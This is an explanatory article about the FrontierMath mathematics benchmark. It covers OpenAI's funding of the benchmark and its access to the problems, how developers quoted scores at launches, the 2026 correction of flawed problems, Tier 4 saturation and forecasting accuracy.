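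The contributors who objected did so mainly because they had agreed to the work without knowing who would get it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* says that a number of them might have refused if they had known about the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access. The contractor who wrote the LessWrong post added that many people accept lower pay from a non-profit than they would from a company like OpenAI. Some contributors had guessed at the sponsor, however. One mathematician commented on the essay that anyone reading between the lines could tell from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious candidate. This person drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision. Even contributors who guessed the sponsor correctly would not have known from that alone that it was getting the solutions.

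### The terms for Tiers 1–3

The terms appear in the clarification and in a conflict of interest statement that Besiroglu and colleagues added to the benchmark's original announcement. OpenAI "fully owns" the 300 problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent.

Although OpenAI had paid for the test and owned the problems, Epoch had the right to publish its results and used that right to report its much lower score for the released o3.

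OpenAI has access to problem statements and their solutions. A developer with both can run its models on the problems and grade the answers itself, as often as it likes and with any settings. OpenAI did this for o3 and o3-mini. A developer with only the statements can still run its models, but it has to solve the problems, or pay mathematicians to solve them, before it can grade the answers. A developer without the statements has to ask Epoch to run the test.

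Epoch's documents use the word "solutions" without specifying whether OpenAI received the mathematicians' full written arguments or only the final answers. Grading requires only the final answers, but with the written arguments a developer could also check whether a model had reached the right answer by valid reasoning.

Epoch AI gave exact numbers in 2026, before it corrected the benchmark:

| Problems (version 1) | Total | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | What Epoch withholds |
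|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, secret | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4, secret | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 statements and their solutions |
| Published samples | 12 | 12 | 12 | Nothing |

Altogether, OpenAI had the solutions to 265 of the 338 secret problems, or 78%.

### The held-out solutions

Epoch withholds the solutions to some problems from OpenAI so that it can compare how OpenAI's models perform on those problems with how they perform on the rest.

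The held-out set was unfinished when OpenAI announced the o3 score, so it offered no check on that score. In his January 2025 comment, Besiroglu wrote as if this safeguard already existed, referring to a held-out set, unseen by OpenAI, "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Elliot Glazer said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set, and according to the clarification a few days later, Epoch was "finalizing" it.

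The description "unseen" was also too strong. Under the terms in the clarification, OpenAI would receive the statements of the held-out problems but not the solutions. The contractor also noticed that Besiroglu had described the set as independently funded in December, whereas according to the clarification, OpenAI had commissioned these problems too and would own them.

The delay arose because Epoch had to draw the held-out set from newer problems. OpenAI already had the problems it used to test o3, and Epoch could not take back solutions it had handed over. The conflict of interest statement describes the held-out set as 50 solutions, chosen at random from those added in a forthcoming version of the benchmark. The statement still gives that version's date as "XX-XX-25", but it is presumably the version of February 28, 2025, which brought the total to 300 problems. Epoch ultimately withheld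 53 solutions.

Choosing at random prevents Epoch from picking unusually easy or hard problems from among the new ones, but the new ones were harder on average than the old ones. The November 2024 set had 180 problems, about 45 of them in Tier 3, and the February set had 300, about 120 of them in Tier 3. If Epoch kept all the old problems and their ratings, about 75 of the 120 additions (63%) were in Tier 3. A random sample of 53 additions would then include about 33 Tier 3 problems (62%), compared with only about 35% of the 247 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, counting the published ones.

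A model should therefore score somewhat lower on the held-out problems even if OpenAI has made no improper use of the rest. A fair comparison must treat each tier separately or adjust for the difference in some other way. It must also allow for chance, since each of the 53 problems accounts for almost two percentage points.

### Tier 4

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4. Epoch AI announced this in the clarification, during the argument over the first 300 problems. The published statement that OpenAI "fully owns" the problems covers only those 300. OpenAI probably owns at least part of Tier 4 too, because Epoch described client ownership as typical of commissioned work.

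This time contributors could find out in advance who the sponsor was. On the website for the symposium where mathematicians finished the problems, Epoch AI named OpenAI as the funder and said that OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath datasets "for evaluations", except for a held-out set. Epoch also paid much more per problem. According to Scientific American, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. At that rate, 50 problems would cost up to $375,000, more than the highest estimate of the fees for the first 300.

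Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it. These rules protected the problems from accidental leaks but did not affect the agreed transfer to OpenAI, which received 28 of the 48 secret problems with their solutions.

Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20 problems. This is a stronger safeguard than the one for Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI can read every problem and could in principle work out the missing answers. The withheld share is also larger, at 42% of the secret Tier 4 problems compared with 18% of those in Tiers 1–3. But with only 20 problems, a single lucky answer adds five percentage points to the score.

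### Version 2

Epoch's corrected version of June 12, 2026 probably left OpenAI's access much as it was. Epoch uses the same sentence on its pages for the old and new versions, saying that OpenAI has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". It gives no updated numbers on the new page.

Epoch removed seven secret problems from Tier 4, leaving 41. If the terms stayed the same, OpenAI now has access to between 21 and 28 of them, depending on which problems were removed, and Epoch withholds the other 13 to 20. Epoch also removed five problems from Tiers 1–3, so it should still be withholding between 48 and 53 solutions there.

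Epoch also corrected 135 problems that it kept. Some of the answers in OpenAI's older copy may therefore be wrong, so OpenAI needs the corrections from Epoch to keep grading its models accurately. OpenAI's scores from the older copy would not be comparable with Epoch's new ones.

### What other developers could see

Google, Anthropic, xAI and other developers could study the published problems. For the unpublished problems, they depended on Epoch to run the test and report the score. Epoch could not have given them the same files as OpenAI without OpenAI's written permission.

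Epoch AI sometimes tests a model before its release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so a developer can get a score in time for a launch without having the problems. But because OpenAI had the problems, it could also test unfinished models whenever it wanted, without telling anyone. Critics thought this was the main advantage of having them, because it might speed up research.

A developer could also obtain the secret statements during testing, because Epoch has to send each problem to the developer's servers if the model runs there. In October 2025, Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on the 48 secret Tier 4 problems through the companies' ordinary web apps. The text of all 48, including the 20 that Epoch withholds from OpenAI, therefore passed through the three companies' computers.

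To use the problems, a company would have to keep the conversations, find the problems among those of its many other users, and solve them, because Epoch does not send the solutions. Some services for business customers store no conversations at all. Nobody has shown that a developer collected FrontierMath problems this way, and an employee asked to do it might well refuse or report it. Still, "held out" means only that Epoch did not hand the problems over, and their text may still have reached the company's machines.

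### The verbal agreement

Besiroglu disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to train its models on the problems and solutions. Neither the formal clarification nor the conflict of interest statement mentions this agreement. The closest wording in Epoch's published terms is the phrase "for evaluations" on the symposium website, which gives the purpose of the access but doesn't forbid other uses.

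The form of the agreement matters because OpenAI owns the problems. An owner can normally use its property as it likes, so any limit on training on them has to come from a separate promise. A verbal promise can be binding, but its terms are hard to prove, especially once the people who made it have left.

Several people who replied to Besiroglu urged him to get the promise in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it, and developers often train on test data without noticing. Another commenter agreed but saw some value in a written promise, because OpenAI would face more legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that it had broken the promise.

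Even if the agreement had been in writing, it would have left a large gap because, as Besiroglu described it, it covered only training. Several critics pointed out that OpenAI could keep to it and still use FrontierMath scores to choose among experimental models. To prevent that, the agreement would have had to limit how often OpenAI could run the test, or at what stage of a model's development.

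## How did developers use FrontierMath scores in later launches?

After o3-mini, OpenAI put FrontierMath scores on its launch pages for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No other developer is known to have used the test as regularly. From December 2025, the scores on those pages seem to have come from tests that Epoch AI ran itself, which made them easier to trust than the o3 score. In September 2026, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any AI system.

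### The scores, launch by launch

The table gives the main results by date of launch or test. Version 1 is the original problem set and version 2 is the corrected set of June 2026, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. "Unclear" in the last column means there is no good evidence either way about the developer's own launch page.

| Date | Model | Version | Score | Tester | Tools | On the developer's launch page? |
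|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | Tier 4: 2% | Epoch AI, paid by xAI | Python | Unclear |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1 | No tier named: 26.3% | Probably OpenAI | Python | Yes |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 1 | Tier 4: 10% | Epoch AI, by hand | Web search, code | No, tested after release |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1 | Tiers 1–3: 38%; Tier 4: 19% | Epoch AI | Python | No, tested after release |
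| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1 | Tiers 1–3: 40.3%; Tier 4: 14.6% | Probably Epoch AI | Python | Yes |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 1 | Tier 4: 31% | Epoch AI, by hand | ChatGPT website | No, tested after release |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 1 | Tiers 1–3: 50%; Tier 4: 38% | Epoch AI, before release | Not stated | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1 | Tiers 1–3: 43.8%; Tier 4: 22.9% | Probably Epoch AI | Not stated | Unclear, but on OpenAI's page for GPT-5.5 |
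| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 1 | Tiers 1–3: 52.4%; Tier 4: 39.6% | Probably Epoch AI | Not stated | Yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 2 | Tiers 1–3: 87%; Tier 4: 88% | Epoch AI | Python | Unclear, but Tier 4 is on OpenAI's page for Astra |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | Tier 4: 97.6% | Epoch AI, before release | Python | Yes |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2 | Tier 4: 95% | Epoch AI | Python | Unclear |
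| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2 | Tier 4: 100% | Epoch AI | Python | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2 | Tier 4: 78% | Epoch AI | Python | Unclear |

### How Epoch took over the testing

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it put the FrontierMath scores in a long table at the bottom of *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The table lists 26.3% for GPT-5, 22.1% for the smaller GPT-5 mini and 9.6% for GPT-5 nano, all "with python tool only". OpenAI had disclosed less about the settings in the o3 livestream. The table also lists 15.8% for the released o3, a number OpenAI did not explain. OpenAI had claimed 25.2% for the earlier version, and Epoch had measured roughly 10%.

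OpenAI probably ran the test behind GPT-5's 26.3% score itself. A single run on Epoch's 290 secret problems could not produce that score, since 76 correct answers give 26.2% and 77 give 26.6%, though an average of several runs could. OpenAI also lacked the solutions to 53 of the 290 problems. The score was consistent with Epoch's own two results for GPT-5, 25% and 29%, whereas OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3-mini had differed by a factor of three.

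OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published on December 11, gives the next scores, 40.3% on Tiers 1–3 and 14.6% on Tier 4. These match 117 of the 290 Tier 1–3 problems and 7 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in Epoch's secret sets. The scores for the previous model, GPT-5.1, also match whole numbers of problems in those sets, 90 and 6. OpenAI did not name the tester, but it has only 28 of the 48 secret Tier 4 problems, so it could not have run the whole tier itself. Epoch almost certainly did, and it must have finished before the launch if the scores were on the page from the first day.

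In early 2026, Epoch AI openly said that it had tested GPT-5.4 before release. It scored GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that spends the most computation on each answer, at 38% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) repeats this score as "38.0%", which doesn't match any whole number of solved problems out of the 48 in Epoch's secret Tier 4 set. Solving 18 gives 37.5%, which Epoch had rounded to 38%, so OpenAI seems to have copied the rounded score and added a decimal place. The other FrontierMath scores on that page, including those for Anthropic's and Google's models, all match whole numbers of problems in Epoch's secret sets.

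Epoch's involvement solved two of the problems with the o3 score. All the models took the same test, usually with the same scaffold, and the test included problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. But OpenAI still chose which results to publish. Its launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed each model's best score across effort settings, which control how long a model thinks. Picking the best of several scores can raise the result slightly by luck alone. According to Epoch AI's results, Astra scored highest at medium effort, so longer thinking brought no visible benefit on a test it had nearly saturated.

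Launch pages also do not reflect later corrections. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting was among the models that had solved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives the model's corrected score at that setting as 17%, or eight problems, while OpenAI's launch page still shows 14.6%.

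### From one score to two

OpenAI's page for GPT-5 listed FrontierMath on a single line without naming a tier, although Tier 4 had come out a month earlier. From GPT-5.2 onward, OpenAI listed Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 separately.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had set a new state of the art on Tiers 1–3, and its score of 40.3% was ahead of the 38% that Epoch AI measured for Gemini 3 Pro. On Tier 4, however, GPT-5.2 had solved seven problems and Gemini 3 Pro about nine. If OpenAI had combined all 338 problems into one score, GPT-5.2 would have come out slightly ahead, at about 37% to 35%, because Tiers 1–3 have six times as many problems as Tier 4. With separate scores, readers could see that GPT-5.2 was behind on the hardest mathematics, but they had to find Google's score elsewhere because OpenAI's table compared GPT-5.2 only with other OpenAI models.

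Both differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Server errors also accounted for part of the lead on Tiers 1–3. Epoch counted ten of the 290 problems as wrong for Gemini 3 Pro because Google's servers kept returning errors, even after at least ten retries on each. If the model had solved those ten at its usual rate, it would have got about four more right and scored around 39%.

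Journalists could also choose which of the two scores to report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) quotes the 40.3% and describes the problems as college-level, some of which take graduate students several hours. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) highlighted Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6%, "nearly double" the 22.9% of Claude Opus 4.7. On Tiers 1–3, the same two models scored 52.4% and 43.8%, a much smaller lead. The standard GPT-5.5, which is probably the fairer match for Opus 4.7, scored 51.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 35.4% on Tier 4.

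In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI went back to reporting a single FrontierMath score, giving a result for Tier 4 but none for Tiers 1–3. OpenAI did not say why. By then a rival model had reached 87% on the easier tiers, so a high score there would not have impressed many people.

### Did OpenAI quote the test more than its rivals?

OpenAI gave FrontierMath more prominence in its launches over time. The summary of results in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the main launch page, cites the AIME competition as evidence of mathematical ability and does not mention FrontierMath. In December 2025, OpenAI included FrontierMath in the table at the top of the GPT-5.2 page, and it did the same for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, it put Astra's FrontierMath Tier 4 score in the opening paragraph.

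Google could not have quoted a FrontierMath score for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro on launch day, because Epoch tested both after their release and Google had no copy of the secret problems to run the test itself. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* includes a table comparing GPT-5.2 with a rival that appears to be Gemini 3 Pro. The table has the rival's scores on most tests, but its FrontierMath scores are blank, as one would expect if Google had published none.

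xAI paid to have its model tested. In July 2025, the month it released Grok 4, it gave Epoch AI money and computing credits for a run on Tier 4. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 got one problem out of 48 right. Connection errors affected eight of the problems, and because the work was urgent, Epoch sent these straight to scoring, which usually meant that they counted as wrong. A fair run might have gone better, but 2% was hardly a score to advertise.

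Meta and the Chinese developers had less to gain from quoting FrontierMath scores because their models were well behind. In Epoch AI's tests on version 2 of Tier 4 between July and September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both scored 46%, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 39%, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 29%.

Epoch AI's security precautions would also have made a launch-day score difficult for at least one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch ran it on the servers of Fireworks, an outside hosting company, "for data security", and an outside company can normally host such a model only after the developer has published it. Fireworks's servers also failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3.

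Anthropic's use of FrontierMath scores is the least clear. OpenAI published scores for several Claude models, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic quoted them too. Until mid-2026, Anthropic had more favorable tests to choose from. In May, Epoch AI reported that Claude models had generally done worse at mathematics, and better at software engineering, than their overall level would predict, although the gap in mathematics seemed to be narrowing.

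Nothing suggests that any of these companies made FrontierMath scores a regular part of its launches, as OpenAI did, though some may have mentioned a score in a technical report. Access explains some of the difference. OpenAI could run most of the test whenever it liked, and Epoch tested at least two of OpenAI's models before release. The other likely reason is that OpenAI usually scored higher than its rivals. Of its four launches with FrontierMath scores from GPT-5 onward, only GPT-5.2 was behind a rival's published score, and only on Tier 4.

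OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives a different reason for valuing the test. It argues that better scores on benchmarks like FrontierMath reflect "not a narrow skill, but stronger general reasoning and abstraction". OpenAI says these abilities carry over to coding, data analysis and experimental design, and are closely tied to progress toward general intelligence.

The claim is partly right, because successive OpenAI models improved at mathematics and most other things together. But a lead in mathematics did not bring a lead elsewhere. In OpenAI's own table for Astra, the model scores ten points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, but eight points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, when both models can use tools. Epoch AI found the same split when it combined many benchmarks into one index for mathematics and another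 for software engineering. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 points, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167.

### The end of the race

In April 2026, the best published Tier 4 score was GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6%. Two months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on Tier 4 for the first time. The next OpenAI model in the record, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0% on Tier 4, solving two fewer problems than Fable 5.

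The corrected problem set explains part of the jump between April and June, but not all of it. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 19 of the 48 secret problems in version 1. For version 2, Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve. Even if GPT-5.5 Pro had failed all 19 of the removed or corrected problems, and would have solved all twelve corrected ones, it would have 31 out of 41, or 76%, while Fable 5 solved 36.

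Epoch AI began testing GPT-6 Astra on August 30, 2026, four days before OpenAI launched it. Astra solved 40 of the 41 secret problems in a single run. OpenAI rounded the score to 98% in the first paragraph of its announcement and wrote that Astra "saturates" Tier 4. It also quoted Greg Burnham, who works on mathematics benchmarks at Epoch: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." News outlets reported the score, and some, including The Next Web (2026), compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0%.

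Epoch came to the same conclusion about a week later, on slightly different grounds. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a September 12 article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated. This measure counts a problem as solved once any model has solved it in any run, so Astra could solve the last one while still failing a problem that another model had already solved.

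Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem. According to 量子位, Pantone said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. Pantone added that it had become hard to be surprised.

Epoch AI's count of Tier 4 problems solved by any AI system rose quickly. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the count was three, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. By October, Epoch reported a total of nine. The count was 13 before Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* puts it at 17 afterward. GPT-5.4 brought it to 20 out of 48 early in 2026. AI systems solved the remaining problems in the corrected set in about another half a year.

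A stricter definition of saturation requires one model to solve nearly every problem in one attempt. Tier 4 met that definition in September too. On September 22, Epoch AI began a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%, and a week later it began one in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%. These models' scores differ from Astra's by only one or two problems, a gap that luck could produce.

Tier 4 can still rank weaker models. Grok 4.7 scored 17% in September, and in October Mistral Large 4 scored 27% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78%. A developer could therefore still use a Tier 4 score to show that it was catching up, but no longer to show that it was ahead.

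### What developers advertise instead

Epoch kept running the test after September, and its November page *GPT-5* lists 100% as the best score on Tier 4. It is unclear whether developers have quoted the test in launches since Astra's. OpenAI, at least, had already begun to place more weight on new results in mathematics as evidence.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI described a solution to an open question in statistical learning theory, about whether more data always reduces a model's expected error in a simple textbook case. The GPT-5.5 launch page includes a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some ordered pattern is certain to appear in it. Two results on the gaps between prime numbers accompanied Astra. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, which the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently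 lowered from 246.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics. Results like these can't saturate, because there are always more open problems, but they are hard to compare. Each developer chooses which problems to try and which successes to announce, and seldom says how many attempts failed.

Epoch responded with a new benchmark that gives every model the same open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from the hundreds of Erdős problems that are unsolved. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Erdős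 problems were already an informal measure of AI's ability in mathematics, and Epoch wanted to make the comparison more rigorous.

Epoch announced the benchmark on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI launched Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on it, and Astra solved two of 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's results tables for the launch include the 97.6% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 but not the 3%.

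## What did the scores say about AI's mathematical ability?

FrontierMath scores ranked models' mathematical ability well, but until June 2026 they understated it. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, and a model could solve a flawed problem correctly and get no credit. On the corrected test, scores rose sharply but the models' ranking changed little. High scores also correlated with success at proving research-level results, though models that had solved nearly all of FrontierMath still failed some of those proofs and often cited earlier work badly.

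### How Epoch found the errors

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in about 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On May 11, 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the whole benchmark. Epoch thought most of these were right and promised new scores once people had checked the flags.

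The final count was higher still. Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12 with these changes:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 203 | 338 |

Epoch thus corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". An otherwise sound problem can have the wrong stored answer. Epoch had earlier listed three kinds of fatal error: an ambiguous problem statement, a wrong stored answer, and a fault in the program that compares a model's answer with the stored one.

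Fixes made in January 2026 show how such errors affected scores. Besides the faulty grading that affected GPT-5.2, Epoch AI found an error in the statement of a Tier 4 problem, corrected it, and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. One of the public sample problems also contained a mistake. Several models answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written but didn't match the stored answer.

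Human reviewers had checked the problems before release, but a full check requires solving the problem again, which can take a specialist days. By 2026, AI systems could do much of this work cheaply. If several strong models keep reaching the same long number and the stored answer is different, the stored answer is suspect.

The rankings barely moved because most errors lowered all the models' scores alike. If one model can solve 40% of the sound problems and another can solve 20%, but 42% of the test's problems are so flawed that no model can get credit for them, their scores will be about 23% and 12%. The better model still scores twice as high, but both models look weaker than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. Correcting the problems restores both scores without changing the order. An error could change the order only if it affected the models differently,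 for example if one of them made the same mistake as the problem's author.

### GPT-5.5 before and after

The standard version of GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 secret Tier 4 problems (35%) in version 1 of the benchmark and 30 of 41 (73%) in version 2.

Removing seven problems explains only a little of the increase. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, its 17 correct answers would be 41% of the remaining problems. The other 32 percentage points come from 13 additional correct answers.

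GPT-5.5 gained 13 correct answers after Epoch corrected 12 problems, and the corrections probably account for most of the gain but not all of it. Even if the model had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterward, they would explain only 12 of the 13 additional answers, and the model would have solved only 18 of the 29 problems that Epoch left unchanged. It more likely solved both groups at a similar rate, which would mean about nine of the 12 and 21 of the 29. In that case, it solved at least four more of the unchanged problems than before.

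Some of those four could be due to luck, since a model never solves exactly the same problems twice. Epoch uses the same standard settings for both versions, so those don't explain the difference. It gives models the same instructions and Python libraries, stops them at a million tokens, and makes them submit an answer once they have used 660,000. The two runs may have differed in other ways, such as the effort setting.

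The scores that OpenAI published at its launches up to April 2026 all come from version 1 of the benchmark, so they understate what the models could do. The GPT-5.5 page gave a score of 35% on Tier 4, but the model could solve almost three-quarters of the corrected tier. Comparisons between models on the same page are much more reliable, because the errors in version 1 lowered all the scores.

Dividing an old score on Tiers 1–3 by 0.57, the fraction of problems that needed no change, gives a rough upper estimate of the share of sound problems a model solved. The 10% that Epoch measured for the released o3 becomes about 17%, and GPT-5.2's 40.3% becomes about 70%. These are upper estimates because a model could sometimes get credit for a flawed problem, for instance by reading an ambiguous statement the way its author intended.

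By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% becomes 91%, slightly above the 87% that put Claude Fable 5 first on version 2. Either GPT-5.5 Pro had solved nearly all the sound problems by April 2026, or some of its 152 correct answers were to flawed problems. Either way, Tiers 1–3 were much closer to saturation that spring than they appeared from a score of 52%.

### What looked out of reach in 2025

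The audit also changes how to interpret Burnham's October 2025 study, which included the 32 runs of GPT-5. Burnham wanted to know how many problems in Tiers 1–3 any model had solved even once, whether by luck or persistence, because later models may soon solve those problems reliably.

Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts raised its pass@N score by about one percentage point less than the previous doubling, and Burnham estimated that the score would level off below 50%. ChatGPT Agent's gains shrank in the same way. It solved 27% of the problems in one run, 34% in two, 40% in four, 45% in eight and 49% in sixteen. Earlier research on other tests had suggested that pass@N grows with the logarithm of N, so that every doubling adds the same number of solved problems. If that were always true, any model would solve every problem given enough attempts.

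Burnham then pooled these runs with all the others Epoch had, 127 in total, from several developers. Together the runs solved 165 of the 290 secret problems, or 57%. The models' abilities overlapped heavily, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that none of the other runs did.

Epoch AI estimated from these figures that unlimited further attempts by GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add seven points to the 57%, and the other models about six more, for a total of at most 70%. Burnham set aside 10% of the benchmark for errors and concluded that about 20% was probably beyond the models of the time.

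This conclusion no longer follows given an error rate of 42%. Burnham's estimate left 30% of the benchmark unsolved, so all the problems that seemed too hard could have been flawed. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the audit left the same share of Tiers 1–3 unchanged. The match is partly a coincidence, because models had probably solved some flawed problems and missed some sound ones. But the models of October 2025 may have come much closer to solving every sound problem at least once than anyone realized.

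Later models soon beat the estimates. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in a single run, a score Burnham had expected GPT-5 never to reach, however many attempts it made. In June, eight months after the study, Fable 5 scored 87%, above the 70% ceiling. But Fable 5 was tested on the corrected problems, and the errors in version 1 might have kept even a perfect mathematician below 70%.

Burnham had also suggested judging future gains by which problems the new models solved. If they were mostly problems that older models had solved occasionally, the new models had become more reliable, whereas solving problems that no model had solved before meant they could do something new. The corrections make this test harder to apply, because a problem can now count as newly solved only because its answer key was corrected.

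### How people did on the same problems

Human results make these scores easier to interpret. In 2025, Epoch held a competition at MIT for about forty specialists and outstanding undergraduates, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. They could search the web and write code, but not use generative AI or ask outsiders for help.

Individual teams generally solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. The combined score of 35% counts every problem that at least one of the eight teams solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, solved five problems, or 22%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. Each of those five problems was also solved by at least one team.

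In the spring of 2025, the best models were about as good at these 23 problems as a strong team working under time pressure. It is hard to conclude more. Survey respondents had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favorite problem, while Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). But Epoch had chosen problems that required less background or suited the participants' knowledge, which reduced the models' advantage.

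The average team's 19% is also hard to compare with scores on the whole benchmark, because 70% of the competition problems came from Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full set. Epoch AI adjusted for this by reweighting the results by tier, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, though it had scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, they should be about 15% and 27%. Epoch's best guess for a human baseline was 30–50%, and it acknowledged that the number was ambiguous.

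The competition took place before the audit, so some of its problems were probably flawed. At the overall error rate, about ten of the 23 would be. A team that solved one of those correctly may not have received credit. This matters little for comparing the teams with o4-mini, since both were graded against the same answer key, but comparing the teams' 19% with a score on version 2 would be misleading.

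### Did people see the scores coming?

Forecasters did very well for 2025 and badly for 2026. The table compares some of their predictions with the results.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tamay Besiroglu, before o3: best score at the end of 2025 | 25% (80% chance of 14–60%) | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey, median: best score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Metaculus: best score at the end of 2025 | 42.4% | 40.7% |
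| Epoch AI: date of a 70% score | First half of 2026 | 87% in June 2026, on version 2 |
| Manifold, May 2026: best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | 60–70% most likely | 100% in September 2026, on version 2 |

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran the survey, which had 421 participants. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one point. But they underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

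Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus came almost as close. Their latest estimate for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%. Another question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, had 293 forecasters and resolved to "No". One reason for doubt on its page was that the benchmark's error rate was "probably 10%".

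These forecasters correctly predicted the published score, but that score was too low. A model that scored about 40% on version 1 at the end of 2025 might have solved up to 70% of the sound problems. Anyone who took the 40% forecast to mean that AI would still fail most graduate-level mathematics was mistaken.

In a report on what AI might look like in 2030, Epoch extended the trend in FrontierMath scores and projected that they would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The best version 1 score that OpenAI quoted in that period was 52.4%. Fable 5 passed 70% on version 2 less than three weeks before the period ended, so the projection came true only because Epoch corrected the test.

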